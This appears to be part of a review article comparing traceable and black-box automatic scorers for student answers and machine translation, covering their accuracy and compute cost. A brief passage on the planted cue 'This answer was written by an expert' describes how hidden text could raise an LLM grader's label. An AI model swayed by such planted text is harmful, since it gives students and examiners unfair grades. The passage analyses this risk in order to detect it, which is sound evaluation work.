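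Explanation methods can disagree widely about which inputs matter most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk scorer with 17 inputs. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but the one LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. An applicant who asked for the main reason for a poor score could therefore get a different answer from each method. The paper advises against averaging the two rankings because the result would not be a consensus.

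Disagreement between attribution methods also makes written explanations harder to check. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used attributions to rank several written explanations of the same answer by how well they matched the model's behaviour. Across 10,880 questions, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first only about a fifth of the time. Some methods may be poor. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2019 benchmark in which many popular methods identified important inputs no better than chance, and the best method varied with the data.

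### Do human graders pass?

Supporters of the results-based view point out that people can't fully explain their grades either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) seem to offer direct evidence of this in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*. They analysed 400 grading records from ten expert tutors who marked 100 stories by secondary-school students. Each record contains marks on ten criteria, adding up to 40, and the passages the tutor cited for each criterion.

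The researchers reconstructed a score from each record. They report that removing a criterion often changed this score a great deal (removing "description" lowered it by 34% on average), while removing cited passages barely changed it. They suggest that tutors may choose passages after deciding on a mark, to justify it.

This result follows largely from the formula. For each criterion r, the reconstruction uses

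$$p_r = \begin{cases} \text{marks}_r / \text{maximum}_r & \text{if the tutor cited at least one passage} \\ 0 & \text{if the tutor cited none} \end{cases}$$

It multiplies each p<sub>r</sub> by a weight, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by 40. The paper expresses p<sub>r</sub> as an average over the cited passages, but every passage for a criterion has the same value, so the number of passages doesn't affect the average.

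Suppose there are only two criteria, each with a weight of one half. A tutor gives 4 out of 5 for plot and cites three passages, then gives 2 out of 4 for characters and cites one. The reconstructed score is 40 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 26. Removing one or two of the plot passages leaves the score at 26, whatever they contain, which makes the passages seem unimportant. Removing all three lowers it to 10, as does removing the plot criterion without changing the weights.

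Talsania and colleagues give detailed figures for removing criteria but none for removing passages, so readers can't tell how many passages they removed. Their check on the method is also weak, because they used the removal results to sort criteria into important and unimportant ones, then removed them again from the same records and found that the important ones mattered more.

The paper also acknowledges that the tutors' actual scores never changed in the experiment, so it can't show what caused them. Tutors may still decide on a score first and cite passages afterward. The paper cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which argued that people often can't report what drove their judgments. A proper test would be to rewrite a cited passage, give the story to comparable tutors and see whether the mark for that criterion changes. Until someone does this, the records don't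 justify holding automatic scorers to a lower standard on the grounds that human graders supposedly fail too.

### What passes, and what a sum leaves out

| Explanation | Remove the words | Plant a cue | Edit the reason | Recompute the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | Passes for some scorers | Could reveal the cue if it covers the whole prompt | No reason to edit | The values add up to the score but don't predict the effect of a change |
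| LLM judge's rationale | Passes for some judges | Usually fails | Uncertain, since models can correct written mistakes silently | Fails, because there is no formula |
| Notes fixed before scoring | Untested | Verdicts change much less | Untested | Fails, because the judge turns notes into scores |
| Errors or labels added up by a formula | Tests the labels, not the sum | The sum passes, but the labels may not | Passes | Passes |

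A SHAP value can differ from the change in score when a word is deleted and the score is recomputed. In the sentence about Serbian troops, SHAP assigned "Austria" a value of −10, but deleting the word raised the score by 15. With a formula such as MQM's, removing a major error always raises the score by exactly 5.

Only the last row of the table passes the strictest test, and it does so by construction. But the sum doesn't explain the errors or labels themselves, which come from a neural network. Kim and colleagues discard the reasons that AnalyticScore's LLM writes for its labels, which seems wise given how poorly judges' rationales perform.

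A planted cue could therefore still change the grade. Suppose the line "This answer was written by an expert" leads the LLM to change the label for "Pandas and koalas have very limited diets" from partial to full. In the earlier example, that change raised the grade from one point to two. The student would see correct arithmetic and no sign of the cue. An examiner who checked the label against the answer might catch the mistake.

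Checking labels one at a time would probably miss a small, consistent bias, such as the possible leniency towards well-written answers mentioned earlier. Kim and colleagues' comparison with human annotators measured how often the labels were right, not what caused them. A testing company could look for this bias by correcting the spelling in a sample of answers without changing their content, then counting how many labels change.

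The sum also doesn't explain the weights. If "Pythons are generalists" adds 1.2 to the total, that is because human graders tended to give higher grades to answers containing it. The statement may not be worth that much under the rubric, and the graders may have been rewarding something else that good students also tend to write.

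## How much accuracy traceable scoring gives up

A scorer that has to add up readable labels can use only what the labels capture, so it may agree with people less often than a scorer with no such limit. Introductions to explainable AI often draw this tradeoff as a curve, with linear models and decision trees at the end that is easy to read but less accurate, and deep neural networks at the other.

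Rudin, who called the trade-off a myth, objects that people usually draw the curve of accuracy against interpretability without any data. Drawing it also means treating the data as fixed, whereas in practice developers examine what a model has learned and correct faults they find in the data or features. A readable model makes these faults easier to find, so it may end up more accurate than a black box whose developers never noticed them.

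Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate readable models exist. On many data sets, a large number of quite different models reach almost the same accuracy. Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For a tolerance ε, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

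Here F is the family of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the most accurate model in the family. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. But even a large set may contain no simple model, and if it does contain one, a developer still needs a way to find it.

The argument is harder to apply to text, because turning an answer into facts that a simple model can use may lose information. Results on student writing are mixed. Condor and Pardos's additive model had a QWK 0.07 lower than DeBERTa's on five science questions, while Zhao and colleagues' concept bottleneck slightly outperformed a black box built on the same network.

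### AnalyticScore on ten exam questions

Kim and colleagues compared AnalyticScore with nine other scorers on the ASAP-SAS questions. The table gives the average QWK with human grades for most of them. GPT-4.1 received the rubric and ten graded answers for each grade, but no training. AutoSAS and AsRRN are earlier scorers built for short answers.

| Scorer | All ten questions | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
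|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human graders | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, without rubric | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| **AnalyticScore**, labels from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| **AnalyticScore**, labels from Llama trained for labelling | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
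| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| AsRRN | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| **AnalyticScore**, labels from untrained Llama | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Condor and Pardos's method | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| AutoSAS | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

AnalyticScore is 0.06 below the best fine-tuned model overall. Compared with the best model in each subject, it is 0.04 lower in science, 0.08 lower in informational reading and 0.09 lower in literature. Kim and colleagues found that none of these subject differences was statistically significant, and the literature figure comes from only two questions.

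Traceable scoring is 0.03 less accurate than BERT but 0.09 more accurate than GPT-4.1 with a prompt. A testing company that now prompts a general-purpose model for grades could gain both accuracy and traceability by switching, if it has graded answers to learn the weights from. A company that already fine-tunes a network for each question would lose accuracy.

The fine-tuned networks resemble a Rashomon set, since models as different as BERT and Llama are within 0.03 of each other. AnalyticScore belongs in the set if the tolerance is 0.06 but not if it is 0.05, and the data don't determine which tolerance is right.

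The accuracy gap also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On the second question, AnalyticScore's 0.86 equalled the best result of any scorer. On the fourth, it scored 0.59, while the best model scored 0.77 and even the prompted GPT-4.1 scored 0.65. Picking the best black box for each question after seeing the results gives an average of 0.79, which no single scorer achieved, so comparing AnalyticScore with that average overstates how much accuracy traceable scoring gives up.

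The apparent loss of accuracy depends just as much on how well the developers train the black box. On the science questions, Condor and Pardos's more readable method reached a QWK of 0.65 in their own paper and 0.64 in Kim and colleagues' version, while DeBERTa reached 0.72 in the first paper and 0.81 in the second. The apparent loss from using the more readable method therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.17, mostly because DeBERTa scored higher.

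High-stakes tests usually require an automatic scorer to have a QWK of at least 0.70 that is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human graders. AnalyticScore meets both limits on two of the ten questions. The fine-tuned Llama with the rubric meets them on four, and on a fifth it just misses because it is exactly 0.10 below the human graders. The traceable scorer therefore meets the limits on two fewer questions, or three fewer if the fifth is counted. A testing company couldn't rely on either scorer for most of this exam.

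### Where AnalyticScore loses accuracy

Two of the scorers in the table use the same network, Llama 3.1 8B. When it labels statements for AnalyticScore, the QWK is 0.71. When it grades answers directly, the QWK is 0.76 without the rubric and 0.78 with it. AnalyticScore never uses the rubric, so the fairer comparison is with 0.76. The loss is then 0.05, though only 0.02 in science.

Poor labels can make the grades much less accurate. AnalyticScore's QWK was only 0.58 when it used labels from Llama before its training. But once the labels are reasonably good, improving them further seems to add little accuracy. On literature, the trained Llama's labels agreed with people's far better than GPT-4.1-mini's did, yet the grades were equally accurate with either. The comparison of labels was small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

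If the labels aren't the main problem, the loss must come from the list of statements or from how the regression combines them. Fifteen statements may miss ideas that earn marks. Adding up weights also can't express every scoring rule, and Kim and colleagues suspect this is the weakness. A developer could fix either fault and keep the scores traceable, by lengthening the list or by using a rule that people can still follow.

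Ten questions are a narrow basis for any general figure. Kim and colleagues say that automatic scorers aren't yet dependably accurate across different settings, citing *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 meta-analysis of short-answer scoring by Michael Hardy, a member of their team. If black-box scorers that do well on one test do badly on another, the accuracy given up for traceability will also vary.

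### Translation scores in 2025

The traceable scorer appears to perform best in WMT's 2025 results. The table shows selected scorers on the 14 language pairs with a reference translation. The segment-level figures are tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy, and the system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy.

| Scorer | How it scores | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of embeddings | 0.558 | 0.791 |
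| chrF | Counts of matching characters | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge that reasons first | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned metric | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned metric that sees only the translation | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel-src | Learned metric that sees only the source | 0.193 | 0.509 |

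Of these, only chrF is fully traceable, because YiSi-1 compares embeddings that people can't read. On single passages, chrF ordered about 15 more pairs per thousand correctly than the best version of MetricX-25, a network with 12 billion weights. On whole systems, it was clearly worse than GPT-4.1. Lavie and colleagues call the single-passage result surprising, since trained metrics had done better in recent years, and say it needs further analysis.

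The learned metrics had not become worse. Juraska and colleagues tested MetricX-25 on the 2024 data, where it was more accurate on single passages than MetricX-24, one of the three best entries that year. On Japanese–Chinese its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 57.7%. For the 2025 test, however, the organisers selected texts that were hard to translate, used longer and therefore fewer passages, and raised the number of language pairs from three to 16. Networks trained mostly on ratings of single sentences in a few languages may be less accurate on paragraphs in Bhojpuri or Maasai, a problem that a program that counts characters avoids because it isn't trained.

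Tied scores may partly explain why LLM judges did poorly on single passages. Sentinel-src scores every pair as a tie, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that people scored equally, which means human ties were fairly rare. If an LLM judge tends to give round numbers, it will produce many more ties. Suppose people give three translations 90, 84 and 70, and a judge gives them 85, 85 and 70. The judge gets only two of the three pairs right. Tie calibration can turn a small difference into a tie, but it can't rank two translations with equal scores.

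This would also explain why Claude 4 was among the best at ranking whole systems but among the worst on single passages, since averages over many passages are rarely equal. GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower segment-level result than Sentinel-cand, which scores a translation without access to the source text or a reference translation. It seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 is really worse at judging translations than Sentinel-cand.

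### Tuned systems and good references

Some of chrF's lead over the learned metrics comes from the choice of translation systems tested. Developers often train a system to score well on a learned metric such as COMET. This may raise its COMET score without producing translations that people prefer. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only systems very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

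| Scorer | All systems | Without probable tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning probably accounts for most of it. The organisers made this comparison only for whole systems, and it leaves chrF's segment-level lead unexplained. Nor does it show that simple counts are immune to tuning. Developers now have little reason to tune a system to chrF, but if they did, chrF's ranking of that system would probably suffer too.

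chrF also depends on the quality of the reference. In some language pairs, people rated the human reference above every translation system, and in others they placed it around the middle. chrF's system-level result was 0.152 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was 0.043 lower and GPT-4.1's 0.030 lower. The groups contain different languages, so the references may not be the only cause. For English–Italian and English–Maasai the organisers supplied no reference, and chrF couldn't produce a score at all.

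A scorer with a good average rank can also be bad at finding the worst translations. When Lavie and colleagues tested this on Serbian, GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 of any automatic scorer, at 74%, while chrF had 17%. GPT-4.1 also beat chrF on the other five language pairs. A company that wants to keep terrible translations from reaching customers would therefore give up much more accuracy by choosing chrF than the segment-level table suggests.

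### Scores from error lists in 2025

chrF is a weak test of traceable scoring, because its inputs are only character matches. A score computed from marked errors would say more, and two pairs of entries come close to testing one. A team from Nvidia entered Q_MQM, which prompted a Qwen 3 model in the style of MQM, and the organisers asked Qwen3 235B for a score. Phrase entered AutoLQA, its error annotator, and EnsembleSlick, which predicts scores with a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and other networks.

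| Entry | Segment level, with reference | System level, with reference | Segment level, no reference | System level, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q_MQM | 0.399 | 0.736 | 0.415 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.368 | 0.790 | 0.434 | 0.712 |
| AutoLQA | 0.398 | 0.707 | 0.453 | 0.597 |
| EnsembleSlick | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.491 | 0.609 |

Which method was more accurate depended on the task and on whether a reference was available. On the 14 language pairs with a reference, Q_MQM was better than Qwen3 235B on single passages and worse on whole systems. On the two pairs without one, it was worse on single passages and better on whole systems. AutoLQA was much better than EnsembleSlick at ranking systems with a reference, but worse at ranking them without one and worse on single passages with or without a reference. Lavie and colleagues list Q_MQM's model only as "Qwen 3", so it may be smaller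 than the organisers' version.

Error lists also often give different translations the same score. Under MQM, every translation with one major error and no others gets −5, whether the error is a wrong name or a reversed meaning. The 2025 measure penalises these ties when people judged the translations to differ in quality. Part of AutoLQA's deficit on single passages may therefore come from the coarse scale. A developer could make the scale finer by averaging the scores from several error lists for the same translation.

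### What changed in 2026

The order on single passages reversed in the 2026 results. *Hy-MT3* reproduces selected official results for WMT's eight priority language pairs and adds its own LLM judge, TransRubric. The measure for single passages is now a version of Pairwise Difference Pearson.

| Scorer | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
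| Gemini 3.6 Flash, official entry | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET (10.7B) | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

LLM judges still lead on whole systems, as they did in 2025, and they now lead by a wide margin on single passages too. Gemini's scores, with a correlation of 0.736, account for about 54% of the variation in how far apart people placed two translations, while chrF's account for 36%. A developer who insists on chrF now gives up a lot of accuracy on single passages, but much less when ranking systems.

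The older learned metrics did not recover in the same way. COMET-22 was barely ahead of chrF on single passages and behind it on whole systems, and the larger xCOMET was behind chrF on both. Black-box scorers are evidently not always more accurate than traceable ones, and the advantage in 2026 belongs specifically to recent large language models.

It is harder to tell why the order changed. The judges are newer models, but the measure, languages, references and way annotators work are also new. Programs that stayed the same give some idea of how much the test matters. On single passages, chrF and BERTScore were 0.001 apart in 2025 and 0.105 apart in 2026. The new measure also penalises ties less, treating a judge that gives two nearly equal translations the same score as only slightly wrong. If ties lowered the LLM judges' results in 2025, some of their improvement comes from the new measure.

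chrF still ranked systems well with the edited and machine-generated references that WMT now uses, though these might have been expected to hurt it. *In the Blind* describes how a team built many of these references and reports that WMT's annotators rated them as if they came from another translation system. Researchers can therefore check whether chrF did worse in the languages where annotators rated the reference lower.

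### What a fair comparison needs

None of these comparisons was designed to measure how much accuracy traceability gives up. To do that, researchers would have to build two scorers from the same base model, give them the same data and the same amount of tuning, and require only one of them to compute its score from readable parts. Uncontrolled differences can change the result, as some of the findings above show. Using a better-trained DeBERTa increased the apparent accuracy loss of Condor and Pardos's method by 0.09, and giving Llama the rubric increased AnalyticScore's by 0.02.

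Training data can have as large an effect. Juraska and colleagues trained the same network once on general quality ratings, mostly from non-experts, and once on scores from experts' MQM annotations. Its segment-level accuracy on English–German was 50.4% with the first set and 54.7% with the second. Comparing a traceable scorer trained on the first set with a black box trained on the second would therefore show a gap of about four points due to the training data alone.

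Prompts also need to be chosen with care. Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 eight different prompts for finding errors in English–Russian translations, without changing anything else. The resulting scores identified the better of two translations between 55% and 63% of the time, depending on the prompt. With only 300 pairs of translations, some of that spread is chance. The prompt that found errors best, with an F1 of 39%, identified the better translation 57% of the time, while one with an F1 of 27% did so 61% of the time. A researcher who chose the prompt by how well it found errors could therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by computing scores from those errors.

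Developers' choices of contest entries are also weak evidence about accuracy. Garland and Berger tried six prompting strategies for their 2026 entry and chose one that asks for a score without a list of errors. They chose it because it was the fastest and cheapest of a few prompts that performed about equally well, so their choice doesn't show that listing errors makes scores less accurate.

A good experiment would also include a third scorer, which sees only the readable labels but may combine them in any way it likes. The total loss then splits into two parts:

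$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{sum}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{labels}}) + (A_{\text{labels}} - A_{\text{sum}})$$

A<sub>text</sub> is the accuracy of a black box given the whole text, A<sub>labels</sub> is the accuracy of a flexible model, such as a neural network, given only the labels, and A<sub>sum</sub> is the accuracy of the traceable scorer, which adds up weights for those labels. Suppose their QWKs are 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71. Only 0.01 is lost because the labels leave something out, and 0.04 is lost because addition is too simple, so the developer should look for a better readable rule rather than change the labels. If the values were 0.76, 0.72 and 0.71, most of the loss would come from the labels, and the developer should improve those instead.

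The table lists the studies that come closest to holding everything else constant. A minus sign means the more readable scorer was less accurate.

| Study | What stayed the same | What else differed | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, answers and human grades | AnalyticScore also learned from o4-mini's labels and used statements from GPT-4.1 | −0.05 QWK |
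| Zhao and colleagues | RoBERTa and the graded texts | The readable scorer also learned from concept labels | +0.007 to +0.019 F1 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Each of four networks, and the essays | The readable scorer also learned from Gemini's ratings | Within about 1.3 percentage points |
| Lavie and colleagues | The Qwen 3 family and the translations | Prompt, and possibly model size | +0.03 at segment level and −0.05 at system level, with a reference |
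| *Hy-MT3* | Gemini 3.6 Flash and the translations | Prompt | +0.008 at segment level and −0.004 at system level |

The last row is the closest match, but it doesn't test traceability, because TransRubric lists a translation's problems and then gives a score that isn't calculated from the list by any formula. The result suggests that asking a strong model to list problems first reduces accuracy very little. It doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost if the score had to follow from the list.

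Among the systems for scoring student writing, AnalyticScore has the strictest design and lost the most accuracy. Each of its labels concerns a single statement, while the two concept bottlenecks rate broader qualities and lost little or no accuracy. Broad ratings may summarize an essay better. They may also leak extra information, in which case the bottlenecks keep their accuracy partly by being less transparent than they look. Testing the bottlenecks for leakage would help decide between these explanations.

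WMT's new rules make it easy to set up a proper comparison of traceable and untraceable scoring for translation. A team could use one model both for its error list, which WMT converts into a traceable score, and for its own separate, untraceable scorer of the same translations. WMT's fixed penalties may not suit the human scale, so the team should also try penalties fitted to an earlier year's ratings. If the fitted penalties closed the accuracy gap between the two scores, that would show the fixed ones had caused the loss, and the score would still be traceable.

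## What each kind of scorer costs to run

Comparisons of accuracy leave out the speed and cost of scoring. These hardly matter to a teacher with 30 answers, but a testing company with a million answers, or a developer filtering ten million sentence pairs, may have to reject an accurate scorer because it is too slow or too expensive. Traceable scorers can be very cheap or very expensive to run, depending on how they obtain the parts they add up to produce a score.

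### Ways to measure cost

A network needs at least enough memory to hold its weights. The larger version of xCOMET has 10.7 billion weights, which take up 21.4 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues (2024), in *xCOMET-lite*, measured peak memory use of 22.3 GB, which is more than many graphics processors (GPUs) have.

A scorer's size is a poor guide to its speed. A network that outputs only a score uses its weights once per text, whereas a language model uses them again for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Researchers therefore also count tokens, calls to the model, or *FLOPs* (individual arithmetic operations). These counts don't measure how long a user waits. A language model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so two scorers with equal FLOPs can take very different times.

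Texts per second is a more direct measure, but it depends on the *batch*, the number of texts the GPU processes together, because some operations take the same time for one text as for many. Larionov and colleagues doubled the batch until the GPU ran out of memory and reported the speed at that point. A website that scores one answer at a time while a student waits would not reach that speed.

The speed advantage of a small metric also depends on the hardware. xCOMET-lite was about 15 times as fast as the large xCOMET on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, but 8 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Without reference translations, xCOMET-lite ran faster on the RTX 3090 than on the A100, at 352 texts per second against 232.

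A dollar figure combines these costs, but prices change quickly. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on translation models, multiplies running time by a standard rate of $0.79 an hour and notes that the real cost depends on hardware and electricity. Users of commercial models usually pay per token instead.

Energy is power multiplied by time. Larionov and colleagues estimate that filtering ten million examples with the large xCOMET would take 142.2 hours and 42.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and emit 15.6 kg of CO₂. Their stated assumptions are 0.05 seconds per example, a GPU that draws 350 watts, and 0.368 kg of CO₂ per kWh. Those assumptions give different results:

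$$10^7 \times 0.05\ \text{s} = 500{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 139\ \text{h}, \qquad 139\ \text{h} \times 0.35\ \text{kW} \approx 48.6\ \text{kWh}$$

The emissions come to 17.9 kg. The printed energy figure would match a GPU drawing 300 watts. The error is small, but 0.05 seconds is only a rough average. At the speeds the paper measured without references on the RTX 3090, the job would take about 115 hours and 40 kWh with the large xCOMET, or 8 hours and under 3 kWh with xCOMET-lite if the GPU drew the same power.

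### What it costs to ask about every statement

AnalyticScore labels each statement by calling its LLM until three votes match, which takes three to seven calls. With 15 statements, one answer takes 45 to 105 calls, while an LLM judge that assigns the grade directly takes one. The literature question has 30 statements, so each answer takes 90 to 210 calls.

Most answers should be near the lower end of this range of calls. Suppose the LLM gives the same label 95% of the time for each of 12 statements, and splits 60 to 40 between two labels for each of the other three. Each clear statement then takes 3.2 calls on average and each borderline one takes 4.1, for a total of about 50.

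The prompt also requires an explanation with each label, although the system discards the explanations. Each reply is limited to 100 words, so 45 calls can produce up to 4,500 words. The student answers average between 24 and 59 tokens, depending on the question.

Fitting the weights takes even more calls, because the regression also needs labels for the training answers. A typical ASAP-SAS question has about 1,400 training answers, so labeling them takes at least 63,000 calls before AnalyticScore grades a new answer. Drawing up the list of statements takes few calls by comparison, because GPT-4.1 reads 1,000 sample answers in a single prompt.

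The number of calls overstates how much more labelling costs than direct judging. Kim and colleagues gave their GPT-4.1 judge a rubric and ten graded answers for each grade, so its single prompt is much longer than a labelling prompt. They report no times, token counts or prices, but they warn that commercial LLMs can quickly become too expensive for labelling in large tests.

Putting all 15 statements in one prompt would reduce the total to between three and seven calls, but Kim and colleagues did not try this. The closest evidence comes from *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025), which puts several translations into one GEMBA-MQM prompt. GEMBA-MQM needs only one call for a traceable score, but every prompt repeats the same instructions and three worked examples. Larionov and Eger cite an earlier estimate of almost $1,000 in fees for scoring 60,000 translations, or about 1.7 cents each,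 though model prices have changed since.

The table shows their results with GPT-4o on English–German. For the rows marked "shortened", a small language model first removed words it predicted the judge would not need.

| Translations per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, in millions | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Correlation with people | 0.613 | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.015 |
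| Tokens, shortened | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Correlation, shortened | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.548 | 0.189 | 0.028 |

Putting two translations in each prompt cut GPT-4o's correlation almost in half. Four shortened translations did much better, with a correlation of 0.548 and half the tokens, but the company would also have to run the small model. GPT-4o-mini's correlation started lower, at 0.455, and was still 0.304 with 16 translations. Texts in a GPU batch don't affect each other, but an LLM processes everything in its prompt together and may mix up the examples. Fifteen statements about one answer might interfere with each other less than separate translations, and newer models may handle both better.

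### A small labeller

Kim and colleagues reduced the cost of each call instead of the number of calls. They used *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one. They drew 10,000 pairs of an answer and a statement from the training answers to all ten questions, and had OpenAI's o4-mini label each pair by the usual vote. They then used a machine with two GPUs to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the replies that agreed with the winning label.

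This raised the average QWK of the grades from 0.58 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 from GPT-4.1-mini's labels. Labelling 10,000 pairs takes as many calls as grading about 670 answers, so a large test would soon recover the expense. After that, the company pays only for its own hardware, and student answers don't have to leave its computers.

The 10,000 pairs came from the same ten questions that Kim and colleagues used for testing. A testing company that adds a new question can't assume that the old labeller will work on it, and may have to pay for more labels from o4-mini.

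In this comparison, even with the distilled labeller, the traceable scorer was less accurate than direct grading and took many times more computation. The same Llama model, fine-tuned to grade answers directly, had a QWK 0.05 higher and processed each answer only once. The distilled labeller processes each answer at least 45 times and writes a reply each time. BERT, a far smaller network, also graded more accurately than the traceable scorer.

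### Compressing xCOMET

Larionov and colleagues made the most thorough study of how to shrink a metric that marks errors. They compared three methods on translations of news from 2022.

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. The software divides the range of the weights into equal steps of size σ and keeps only the number of the nearest step:

$$x_q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma} + x_0\right)$$

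Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 0.75 and each gets 3 bits, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 7. Then σ is 1.75/7 = 0.25, and the offset x₀ is 4. A weight of 0.30 becomes 5.2, which rounds to 5, and the software later converts the 5 back to 0.25. GPTQ also chooses each layer's rounded weights to change the layer's output as little as possible.

*Pruning* removes parts of the network. Larionov and colleagues removed 8 or 16 of the encoder's 48 layers, choosing those just before the last one because few later layers depend on them. They then retrained a small share of the remaining weights to recover some of the lost accuracy.

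Distillation started with 500,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs and kept only those that xCOMET rated highest. Translation systems of varying quality translated the sentences again, and a program damaged some of the good translations, for example by dropping 15% of the words. The large xCOMET then scored the results and marked their errors, which produced 14 million training examples. The smaller model trained on them was mDeBERTa, which has 278 million weights, 2.6% as many as the large xCOMET.

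In the table, correlation is Kendall correlation with human scores, memory is the average peak for a batch of eight, and speed is the median at the largest batch that fitted.

| Version of the 10.7B xCOMET | Correlation | Memory (GB) | Texts per second, RTX 3090 | Texts per second, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.433 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| 8 bits (GPTQ) | 0.433 | 13.8 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
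| 4 bits (QLoRA) | 0.429 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 22.3 |
| 3 bits (GPTQ) | 0.435 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 8 layers removed | 0.417 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 26.8 |
| 16 layers removed | 0.398 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 33.3 |
| xCOMET-lite (distilled) | 0.388 | 1.6 | 146.1 | 180.2 |

Quantisation to 3 bits cut memory use by 64% with no loss of accuracy, but it made the metric three times slower on the consumer card. Larionov and colleagues attribute the slowdown to GPU code that was not optimised for the format. The delay might be acceptable to someone with a small GPU, but not to someone scoring ten million sentences. QLoRA saved nearly as much memory without slowing the metric.

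Combining distillation with 4-bit quantisation left a correlation of 0.379. Pruning the distilled metric reduced its correlation to 0.264 at best.

The paper reports that xCOMET-lite keeps 92.1% of the large xCOMET's quality, but doesn't show the calculation. The figure may be an average, since the correlations work out to 90% with references and 94% on a second data set without them. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because COMET-22, an older metric with twice as many weights as xCOMET-lite, reaches 83% of the large xCOMET's quality with references by the same measure.

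When Larionov and colleagues trained the same small network on human ratings alone, without the 14 million machine-labelled examples, it reached only 0.298. Labelling that many examples would take one A100 about 173 hours at the speed in the table, but other users can simply download the finished metric.

For traceability, it matters more whether the compressed versions still find the right errors. The student learned from marked errors as well as scores, but Larionov and colleagues report only how well the scores agree with people's. A compressed metric's scores could still agree with people's even if it lost much of its ability to mark errors, since only two ninths of the original xCOMET's score comes from the errors it marks. A company that wants the error marks should test them again after compression.

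Earlier projects compressed metrics that output only a score. According to Larionov and colleagues, FrugalScore (2022) distilled BERTScore and a similar metric, and COMETinho (2022) is 80% smaller than COMET and more than twice as fast. In their own test, COMETinho scored 0.311 and COMET-22 scored 0.361. EffEval (2023) replaced the large networks inside such metrics with small ones. Larionov and Eger report that one of these, TinyBERT, made scoring 27 times faster.

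### Judges that reason before they score

Each token of reasoning that a judge model writes out takes additional compute. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models list a translation's errors, then computed the score from those errors with MQM-style penalties. One of the models, QwQ 32B, took 12 minutes to evaluate 1,000 English–German translations on four A100 GPUs.

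Much of that reasoning seems to have been wasted. The models wrote about as much for easy translations as for hard ones, and QwQ wrote the most but was not the most accurate. In nearly half of the comparisons, a reasoning model did worse than the ordinary language model it was built from.

Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned QwQ on 11,960 short examples that imitate a human annotator. Each lists the errors by severity, adds up the penalties and gives the score. The new version, ThinMQM, produced output about 35 times shorter and took 40 seconds instead of 12 minutes. Its average accuracy rose from 68.3 to 72.2, slightly above xCOMET's 71.9. If each GPU cost $0.79 an hour, scoring a million translations would cost about $630 before this training and $35 after it.

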